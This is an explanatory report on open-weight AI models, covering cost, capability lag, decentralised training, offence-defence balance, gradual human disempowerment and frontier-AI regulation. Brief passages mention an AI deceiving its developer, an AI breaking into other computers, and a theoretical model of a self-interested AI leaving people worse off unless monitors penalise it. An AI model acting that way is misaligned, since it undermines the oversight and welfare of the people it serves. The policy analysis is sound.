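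Large open models are free to download but cost money to run. Muse Spark Open, which Meta released on 15 October 2026, has 816 billion parameters. It uses only 42 billion of them, about 5 per cent, at each step, but the machine has to keep all of them in memory. At one byte per parameter, that takes 816 gigabytes. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance with its new Muse Spark* reported that two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers can hold the model, because together they have up to a terabyte of memory. This puts it within reach of a small business or a determined hobbyist, although it wouldn't fit on those two computers at two bytes per parameter.

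Most users will rent the hardware instead, and competition between hosts keeps prices low. AISI calculated that, on tasks both models always solved, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at list prices and DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, $0.28.

### How far behind open models are

Researchers measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by taking an open model's score on a set of tests and finding when a closed model first did as well. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses an index that combines many benchmarks. It found that since January 2026 the best open models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Other measurements range from two to ten months, and several of them are collected in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

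| What researchers measured | When they reported it | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| General capability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber tasks, open models of January to September 2025 (AISI) | mid-2026 | 6 to 10 months |
| Cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (AISI) | mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Length of task a model can complete (Mozilla) | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
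| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cyber capability, GLM-5.3 (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Estimates of the gap between open and closed models vary partly because the tests demand different things. On 70 short cyber tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. It did less well in a simulated attack on a corporate network, where it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it can't tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to stick to a long plan. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed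 American models.

The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the date of measurement. *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese news summary from HeadTopics, reports machine-learning engineer Sebastian Raschka's comparison of models on a fixed index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a closed model released 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open release. Measurements taken on the day an open model is released therefore make open models look closer to the frontier than they usually are.

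A lag of only a few months can also mean a considerable difference in ability. By Mozilla's figures, the length of task that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. If closed models start improving faster, the same lag will represent a bigger gap.

The lag may now be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that it could reach nine months for Chinese models, many of which are open. The United States has tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent chips to Chinese companies, and American labs are making distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, harder. Many observers credit distillation for much of China's progress, though several Chinese labs deny this. However,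 nine months is a forecast, and Raschka's count does not yet show the lag growing.

Token and download figures suggest that open weights have spread much further among software developers than among the general public, although the figures don't separate open models from closed ones. On OpenRouter, which serves mostly developers, Chinese labs' models produced 73 per cent of the tokens in the week to 3 December and American ones 19 per cent, UA.News reported. American models had 81 per cent of app downloads in the third quarter.

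### Training a model together

Volunteers can train their own model instead of waiting for a company to publish one. In decentralised training, many contributors lend machines over the internet, ideally with nobody in charge. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes this from distributed training, in which one large company links several of its own data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5.

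Both usually rely on data parallelism. Each site has its own copy of the model and trains it on a different part of the data. The sites then exchange their updates, combine them, and continue from the same new weights.

These exchanges are the bottleneck. A model with 10 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 20 gigabytes, which take 160 seconds to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. If each training step takes five seconds and the sites synchronise after every step, their chips are idle 97 per cent of the time. Newer methods let each site train alone for hundreds of steps before sharing the result. With 500 steps between exchanges, the chips compute for 2,500 seconds and then sit idle for 160, or 6 per cent of the time. However, the copies of the model diverge between exchanges, and combining them can lose some of what each has learned.

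A larger model, with a trillion parameters, would take over four hours to send on the same connection, and its weights alone would fill two terabytes of memory at every site. Several machines can split one copy between them, but they must then exchange data during every step. Kryś and colleagues consider it an open question whether similar savings are possible for these exchanges.

By mid-2025, startups such as Prime Intellect and Nous Research had trained models of about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 learned from about a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²² operations at the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about 1,100 times as many, and that Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶, about 8,300 times as many, though it calls both estimates speculative. Moonshot's open-weight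 Kimi K2.5 took nearly 100 times as many as INTELLECT-1. Decentralised projects were growing quickly, but at that point a single company could, by publishing its weights, give people a model trained with far more compute than volunteers could gather themselves.

Contributors gain shared ownership and can use private data without handing it to a company. In a network with no central point, nobody could withdraw the model or switch it off, although no project had fully achieved this by mid-2025. Investors and whoever lends the chips bear the costs. The leading startups had raised about $145 million in total, less than a third of the $480 million that *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) gives as the cost of training Grok 4.

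Better methods for training across sites won't necessarily favour small players, because large companies can also use them to link data centres when they can't find enough electricity in one place. Volunteers may do better to train a company's open-weight model further, since that stage needs less communication between sites.

### Public chips and joint projects

Governments can also pay for the chips. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and published its weights, data and training code, which is more than any of the sixteen notable releases offered. Researchers can use public machines without accepting a company's terms, but they have to secure time from whoever runs the machines, and taxpayers pay for them.

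In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues reported that the Jupiter supercomputer in Germany had 24,000 chips and that the European Union planned five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 each by 2027. The EU's total commitments came to over €20 billion. If each chip is counted as one H100-equivalent, 500,000 chips would be more than six times the 79,000 H100-equivalents they counted in the G7 countries outside the United States, but less than half of the 1,079,000 that the United States already had in October 2025.

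The paper proposes that middle powers build frontier models together, because a country that buys access to closed models can lose it, one that relies on open weights stays behind, and one that backs a national champion pays for everything alone. Sharing makes economic sense because training a model costs the same however many countries benefit, while each country's cost of running it depends on how many people use it. The paper projects that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of a leading cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. A serious programme would need several training runs.

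Members would gain both use and control, through guaranteed access and a vote on what the project builds. The United States could still hold the project back, because the chips would in practice be American. The pool of available talent may also be smaller than the proposal suggests. It counts 87 of the 100 most cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China, but that total includes people who left those countries and may not want to return. A joint project would not necessarily spread AI beyond its members, who would decide whether to license the models or publish them. If it reached the frontier, it would also add a competitor to the race.

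The paper argues that governments will probably stop companies from releasing open weights as models become more dangerous. By late 2026 this had not happened. Mozilla notes that the US government debated a ban and decided against it, and companies in both the United States and China were still publishing large open-weight models.

### When openness pays

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit that encouraged its researchers to publish and promised to share any patents with the world. By March 2023, when it reported on GPT-4, it withheld the model's size, data and training methods, citing competition and safety. It published model weights again in August 2025, two days before it released GPT-5. The open model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 141 on Epoch AI's index, below GPT-5's 150.

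Meta has alternated between releasing its models openly and keeping them closed. Meta's *Releasing New AI Research Models to Accelerate Innovation at Scale* (2024) stated that access to state-of-the-art AI creates opportunities for everyone, although the licence for Chameleon, one of the models released that day, allowed only research. Meta's open Llama models then got a middling reception, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Muse Spark, which replaced them in April 2026, was closed, and Fortune (2026) noted that few people could use it outside Meta's own products. In August Meta released the weights of the smaller Muse Glimmer, and in October those of a version of Muse Spark.

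Meta may have closed Muse Spark's weights partly because it finally had a model better than any available for free. Epoch AI scored Muse Spark at 155 when it came out, close to the 156 to 159 of the best closed models that spring and above the 152 of Kimi K2.6, the strongest open model. The uncertainty ranges of these scores overlap, however, and Zuckerberg had promised open models when Muse Spark launched. By August, Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) described openness as part of Meta's effort to set itself apart from OpenAI and Anthropic.

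Chinese companies have become more competitive by releasing open models. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes how DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot compete with closed American models by offering cheaper ones that customers can adapt and host themselves. Customers who hesitate to send confidential data to a company in China can run that company's model on their own computers. Moonshot has continued to release open models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, which *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) calls the largest open model in the world. But Alibaba, which published many of its Qwen models, offered Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only through its own service.

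Publishing a model's weights makes commercial sense when a company loses few sales by doing so and the model encourages people to buy something else the company sells. Nvidia sells chips and Amazon rents out computers, and both released open models in 2026. UA.News reported that Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint, thinks open models may bring such companies business but considers lasting revenue from them uncertain. Companies without another business face more risk, particularly when rivals keep cutting prices, as DeepSeek and MiniMax did after a round of American releases described in PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*.

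Governments can also influence decisions about open source. Xi Jinping called for open source in July 2026, but in the same speech he asked for security and controllability. Webster concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness with control.

A company has the most to lose from openness when it is ahead. Zuckerberg calls even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable", and a company that published the weights of the world's best model would give that lead away. In his essay, he promises to release "some" open models, which leaves Meta free to keep its best ones closed. So far, no company with the world's best model has published its weights. In AISI's cyber tests, which go back to 2023, the most capable models have consistently been closed.

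## What happens when many people hold powerful AI

Zuckerberg's case for distribution assumes that many people with capable AI would keep one another in check. This works only if people can defend themselves about as well as others can attack them, nobody has so much more AI than everyone else that the others can't check them, and people keep deciding what their own AI does. Researchers have tested parts of the claim about attack and defence on existing systems, but the worry that people could lose control of their AI rests mostly on theory.

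### Defence without a protector

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has a plan for helping defence keep up with attack. He first proposed it in a November 2023 essay, according to the d/acc Research Group, and developed it in *d/acc* (2025). The name stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. People would speed up technologies that protect more than they harm, and choose ones that work without giving more power to a central authority. Buterin links these two aims because he thinks free and decentralised societies do well when defence is easy, while easy attack leads people to fight until the strongest rules or to accept a permanent protector.

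He illustrates the idea with a pandemic in 2042. People carry air testers, which get a software update for the new virus almost as soon as scientists have sequenced it. Filters clean the air indoors, and any modern medical facility can soon make a vaccine from open instructions. About 60 per cent of people put on a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected, and the outbreak is over in two months. The arithmetic is plausible. If each case would infect two people even with filtered air, and 60 per cent of cases infect nobody, the average falls to 0.8 and the outbreak shrinks. This defence doesn't depend on finding the attacker, if there was one, but someone has to pay for the filters and testers years in advance.

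Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also want stronger defences. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that no developer can build a model that is impossible to misuse, because harm depends on context that the model lacks. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketing campaign from a phishing attack. They would therefore rely mainly on defences against the attacks themselves, such as email filters, browser protections and the screening of orders for biological materials.

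They call this approach resilience and contrast it with nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous capabilities out of most people's hands. Their follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), warns that nonproliferation relies on a single chokepoint. If someone found a much cheaper way to train models, the barrier would fail all at once, and a society that had neglected its other defences would suffer more.

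Kapoor and Narayanan's best precedent is software that finds bugs. Fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks, have for years found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone can download them, including criminals, but they are used mainly for defence, partly because defenders can examine their own systems from the inside. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, with internet worms causing billions of dollars in damage and teenagers taking down major websites before defences improved. They expect AI could upset the balance between attack and defence again and put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

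Resilience also requires many organisations to spend money guarding against dangers that may never reach them, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the US government has done too little. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc*, a forum post, similarly objects that Buterin's plan works only if people keep building defensive technology even when their incentives favour something else. One of Buterin's ideas would change those incentives by making people liable if an AI hacked into their equipment and used it to cause a catastrophe. Owners would then have a reason to secure their machines.

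He is more persuaded by the criticism that there may be too little time to build the defences if superintelligence is only about six years away. For that case, he suggests being able to pause most of the world's industrial AI chips.

### When one attacker is enough

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has a more basic objection, the vulnerable-world hypothesis, which is quoted in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, a forum post about his paper. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals from doing things that almost everyone abhors, the world can't reliably solve its collective problems, and at least a few people would cause destruction even at great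 cost to themselves.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, in which a black ball is a technology that destroys the civilisation that discovers it. In his "easy nukes" example, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from ordinary materials. In reality, a bomb happens to require enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to get, but nobody knew that in advance.

A balance of power is little help against such a technology because it relies on deterrence, and some attackers don't fear retaliation while others expect not to be identified. Suppose a million people can each build a weapon, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year. The chance of at least one attack that year is 63 per cent. If defences stop 99 per cent of attacks, the yearly chance of a successful one falls to 1 per cent, but the chance of at least one success over 50 years is still 39 per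 cent. If a single success would be a catastrophe, preventing it requires either nearly perfect defences or very few people with the means to attack.

Bostrom thinks that stabilising a vulnerable world would take far more preventive policing and global governance. Buterin discusses a hypothetical extreme of this, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads video and audio for machines to interpret. Buterin replies that central authorities are often the source of the danger. During the Covid pandemic, for example, the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. This is a good reason not to trust a single authority with everyone's safety, but it doesn't show that decentralised defences could stop every weapon. It is also unknown whether any black ball exists. Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet*, which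 supports taking the hypothesis seriously, leaves open whether it is true.

### Patches spread faster than vaccines

Defenders have an advantage in software because a patch can be copied at almost no cost and installed on machines all over the world within days. AI already helps them find the flaws to patch. Narayanan and Kapoor report that Google added language models to its fuzzing tools and found potential security problems more effectively than before. Hugging Face used an open-weight model to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents.

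Fixing software flaws often takes longer than finding them. Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April 2026, can find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic first gave it only to a group of critical infrastructure companies, through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their systems before attackers had anything similar. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) points out that finding a flaw does not fix it, and that the people who patch software often can't keep up with the reports they already receive. It also notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the US cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget.

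Project Glasswing gave defenders an advantage by withholding the model from everyone else, so it supports staged release more than immediate distribution. The advantage is also short, because two leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at cyber tasks in the AISI tests. A hospital that takes a year to replace its software would still be exposed when open models caught up. The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but it would put more effort into repairs and less into controlling access. Nobody has yet shown whether attackers or defenders gain more overall from current models.

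Biological attacks are harder to defend against than cyberattacks because nobody can copy a vaccine like a software patch. Scientists have to test it, factories have to make it, and people have to agree to take it. Attackers face obstacles too, since they need materials, equipment and tacit knowledge, the practical skill learned by doing. The danger from spreading AI therefore depends partly on how far AI can replace that skill.

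Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. They randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 participants could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could not use language models. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Laboratories use this virus to carry genes into cells.

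The main test was whether a participant could grow cells, assemble DNA and produce the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) did all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A difference that small could easily be chance. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with it and 55.3 per cent without, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with AI also got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their chance of success. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

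The trial was too small to rule out a considerable effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants didn't have to obtain the materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. The models ran without the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests, so those filters can't explain the weak result, and the trial is a rough guide to what a novice could have done with an open-weight model of similar ability.

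The trial tested mid-2025 models, though, and the researchers warn against treating the result as a worst case. Newer models may help more, and trained biologists might get more out of any model because they can recognise wrong answers. The result is somewhat reassuring about novices in 2025, but it doesn't show whether giving everyone a much better model would be safe.

Kapoor and Narayanan would strengthen the physical obstacles to an attack by screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and paying trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures protect people whether or not an attacker used AI.

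### The same model on a thousand times the hardware

Even if defence keeps up in general, people can check one another only if they are reasonably well matched. Giving everyone the same model doesn't ensure this. Suppose one person runs a single copy of a model and a company runs 1,000. Both search a program with 10,000 components for a serious flaw, and each copy can check ten components a day. The person needs 1,000 days to check everything, and the company needs one. If they start together and search in random order, the person will find the flaw first about once in 2,000 tries.

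If the company is defending the program, this helps everyone who uses it, because a lone criminal will rarely find the flaw first. That supports Zuckerberg's view that the police should have more compute than the people they are trying to stop. If the company is the attacker, or sells its services to one, a person defending the program has almost no chance of finding the flaw first.

Running more copies of an AI helps less when work can't be done in parallel. If a tenth of a project consists of steps that must happen one after another, such as growing cells or getting a permit, 1,000 copies finish it less than ten times as fast as one. Rules can also limit what extra copies achieve. In court, a judge gives each side its turn, but nobody enforces turns in a market or a cyberattack.

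The gap can widen over time if the company reinvests more of its earnings. Suppose the company and the person both earn a 20 per cent yearly return on their compute, but the person spends half of that return on living costs. In ten years, the company's lead grows from 1,000 times to almost 2,400 times. Data may matter as much. A company that sees millions of customers' transactions can give its AI copies information that nobody else has, though defenders have the advantage of knowing their own systems better than an outsider does.

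Small actors can make up some of the difference by working together. A thousand people who split the search between them would match the company, and one patch would protect them all. This is roughly how open-source software communities find bugs. But the small actors have to organise before the attack, and the company can direct all its copies at one target at a time.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, defends decentralisation in *All Watched Over* (2026) but recognises that the rising cost of AI makes it harder. The computer hobbyists of the 1970s could hope to take power from large institutions because computers were becoming small and cheap. AI systems are getting bigger and more expensive, so the few organisations that can afford them might capture all the economic value they create. Barak argues that people and legislators can still choose how to trade efficiency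 and safety against individual autonomy, and that no one should have a monopoly on intelligence. He compares this with the checks and balances in the US constitution, which can work without citizens being equally rich as long as the richest can't overrule courts and legislatures.

### Handing over decisions one at a time

People could also lose control of AI even if they all had similar amounts of it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI seizing power or any company or country winning the AI race.

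The economy, government and culture serve people fairly well today, partly because people steer them by voting and by choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that these systems need people to function. Companies need workers, who then have money to spend as customers. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse an order. Even a harmful ideology can do only limited damage before it runs out of followers to spread it. If AI can do all this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments will have less reason to care what people want.

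Competition would drive the change. A company in which people check every decision will be slower than one that lets its AI decide. A company can also copy an AI for the price of the compute, while a human expert takes years to train. Suppose careful companies produce 90 per cent of an industry's output and grow by 5 per cent a year, while their less careful rivals grow by 10 per cent. The rivals will catch up in about 47 years. If the rivals grow by 50 per cent a year, they will catch up in about six. The speed of the change therefore depends on how much a company gains by leaving people out. It can happen even if nobody wants people to lose control, and however many companies are competing.

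States face similar pressure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that a government might look irresponsible for rejecting superior military AI, even though people may be unable to oversee it meaningfully. It suggests that countries could do best by insisting that their adversaries keep humans in control.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that if the state repaired the economic damage, for instance by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, the problem could move from the economy to politics. People would have enough to live on, but they would depend on the government's payments while the government no longer depended on their taxes. The researchers compare this to rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

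The rentier states are evidence that a government's source of income affects how it treats people, although those governments still need human officials and police. The rest of the argument extrapolates to AI that can replace people in almost every role. When Kulveit and colleagues wrote, workers still received about 60 per cent of US national income, much as they had for over a century, so the shift the researchers fear was not yet visible in that figure.

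Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, turns part of this argument into a bargaining model. People and AI divide one unit of resources. AI has made resources *s* times as productive in human hands, so people need a share of only 1/*s* to be as well off as they were before AI. The AI can produce a fraction θ of its full output without any human help, and it needs to leave people a share of at least *m* to keep their labour and institutions going. If it cares only about its own goals, a deal can leave both sides better off only when

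*θ < 1 − max(m, 1/s)*

If *s* is 10 and *m* is 5 per cent, the limit is 0.9. People need 10 per cent of resources to match their old standard of living, and once the AI can produce more than 90 per cent of its output alone, it gains nothing from a deal that gives them that much. It may still leave them about 5 per cent to keep them working, but they end up worse off than before AI. Once it can produce more than 95 per cent alone, it loses more by giving them even that share than it gains from their work. When it needs no help at all, people can secure their old standard of living only if they can make it lose more than 10 per cent of what it could produce. Otherwise they have to rely on the AI caring about them.

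This result is theoretical, concerns future systems, and treats all of humanity as one party. But Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool, the people who control it take its place in the bargain. The result then describes what happens to people with little AI when those with a lot of it no longer need them.

### Would people let it happen?

The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people would still own the machines. If AI did all the work, the income would go to the owners of capital, and competition would give them no reason to let AI systems own anything. Governments could tax whatever the AI systems did earn. The post therefore predicts that power would end up with a small group of people. Its rough guess is that this, or a catastrophe from misaligned AI, is about ten times as likely as everyone losing power to AI that is technically aligned. It describes AI-enabled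 coups as an even greater worry.

This is a strong reply to the claim that everyone would lose power, but it doesn't help the case for distribution, because power isn't balanced if only a few owners keep control. Ownership may also come to give people less control than it does now. The British government does many things in the king's name that the king doesn't decide, and people whose agents manage investments too complex for them to follow could end up in a similar position.

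The post answers that owners and leaders could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and that the few companies and states in the lead could then agree to stop. But this depends on there being few of them. The post's own most plausible version of gradual disempowerment has about 20 frontier companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of firms adapting models for different customers. Many people in that world choose AI that flatters them and plays down the danger, and those who want the truth are a shrinking minority. Spreading the technology more widely makes a takeover by one group less likely, but it also makes it harder to reach an agreement to slow the handover of decisions to AI.

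Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises scenarios in which every feedback loop makes the danger from AI worse and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He thinks these scenarios leave out how people react. In the past, people have organised against new technologies, governments have changed course, and the expectation of a change has caused conflict. He uses these precedents to show that AI's future could go many ways, but he does not predict that resistance will succeed.

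Workers can strike and soldiers can refuse orders while employers and governments still depend on them, but protest would be much weaker against a state that could automate its police. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that society can respond as problems appear, because the change would be slow. That argument is reasonable as long as people recognise the problem before they lose the means to correct it.

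Some legal scholars put more trust in existing institutions. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a corporate form for AI agents, argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but fear they will matter less if officials rely on AI to write and carry out the laws.

Handing over decisions isn't always a loss, however. A patient who lets a surgeon operate gives up control of the operation but can still refuse it or choose someone else. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues more generally that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise treats disempowerment as permanent only if people lose their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. By that standard, it matters most whether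 people can still replace an AI system once they depend on it.

Buterin would make users liable for harm their AI causes, to encourage them to choose tools that respond regularly to their wishes over agents that act alone. He accepts that decentralisation without defensive technology offers no good way to address the risk that humanity as a whole loses power to AI.

Mohseni's model suggests that designing AI systems well at the start isn't enough to keep them aligned. If variants that keep more resources for themselves also spread faster, the population stays aligned only while somebody reliably penalises the misaligned ones. Monitors can do this, as can developers by retiring a model and customers by switching to another. Wide distribution gives customers more models to choose from, but a developer can't retire a model that people have already downloaded.

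## Rules for developers, and how they have held up under competition

Governments that regulate frontier AI aim most of their rules at the few companies that train it, because those companies can test, change or withhold a model before releasing it. Such rules have four parts: a trigger that determines which companies or models the law covers, duties for the companies, an inspector who checks whether they comply, and a penalty if they don't.

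Compute is the easiest trigger to apply, because a company knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before it starts. But a compute threshold misses dangerous models that take little compute to train, and it covers a growing number of ordinary ones as chips get cheaper. A revenue threshold exempts startups and universities, but a well-funded laboratory with few customers can also stay below it. A capability threshold tracks the danger most closely, but somebody has to test the model first, and companies and regulators can disagree about what the results mean.

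### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. Every developer of such a model must keep technical documentation, tell those companies what the model can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

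Developers have heavier duties if their model poses "systemic risk", meaning it could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this risk once training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations, which 20,000 H100s at 40 per cent efficiency would reach in about two weeks. The European Commission can also designate models trained with fewer operations. The developer must then test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from intruders.

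Developers who publish a model's weights still have these heavier duties. Some open models are exempt from part of the paperwork, but those with systemic risk are not. A company that wants to release a frontier model openly therefore has to assess the risks before it publishes the weights, while it can still address them.

Companies can show that they comply with their legal duties by following a voluntary code of practice that independent experts drew up in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it.

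The duties began on 2 August 2025, and models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

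### American states and Washington

US states have led the way on AI regulation (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). California's law has been in force since the start of 2026, and New York's will take effect a year later. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
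| Trigger for the main duties | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and yearly revenue above $500 million | The same two thresholds |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new frontier model | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

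The American compute threshold is ten times the European one. By Epoch AI's speculative estimates, GPT-5 falls between the two and Grok 4 is above both. California counts later fine-tuning towards the total, though, so a developer's own figure could be higher than Epoch AI's.

California's law requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. But it counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone is killed or injured, so developers may not have to report an AI system that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone. A model that deceives its developer can qualify separately as an incident.

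A company can also satisfy a disclosure law with a document that has little effect on its decisions. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the newsletter writer thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own safety policy. He takes this as a sign that companies will submit one text for the law and keep another "for real".

The penalties differ even more than the thresholds. If a company with yearly sales of €50 billion delayed a model by six weeks and lost a tenth of its sales in that time, it would lose about €580 million. A $1 million penalty is negligible by comparison. The largest European fine would be €1.5 billion, which would deter the company from breaking the rules if it thought it had more than about a 38 per cent chance of paying in full. Losing access to the European market could cost it far more.

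In June 2026, President Trump ordered a scheme that lets companies volunteer their frontier models for government review before release. OpenAI published its own plan for federal rules the next day, and Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a bipartisan draft bill the same week (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). In *a blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI argues that the federal government has resources no company can replicate, such as classified intelligence and secure computing.

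Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a tougher bill on 24 September. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). A single violation that lasted a year could cost about $91 million.

### Promises without legal force

Companies wrote their own safety policies before most of these laws existed. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires extra safeguards as models reach specified levels of capability, but the company judges its own compliance and can rewrite the policy at any time.

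In February 2026, Anthropic revised its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, Semafor reported, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This fits the race models in which a larger lead leaves more room for caution. Anthropic might answer that a pause by one company among equals achieves little. Still, it dropped its original promise as competition grew, and nobody outside the company could enforce that promise.

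On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its starting point is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", in the words quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company promises four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking other systems
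- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed Trump's "super intelligence" accord. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

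The accord sets no compute or capability threshold and no penalty, and it lets companies choose their own auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it establishes no government-appointed auditor or single method of testing. Two companies could therefore pass very different audits. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

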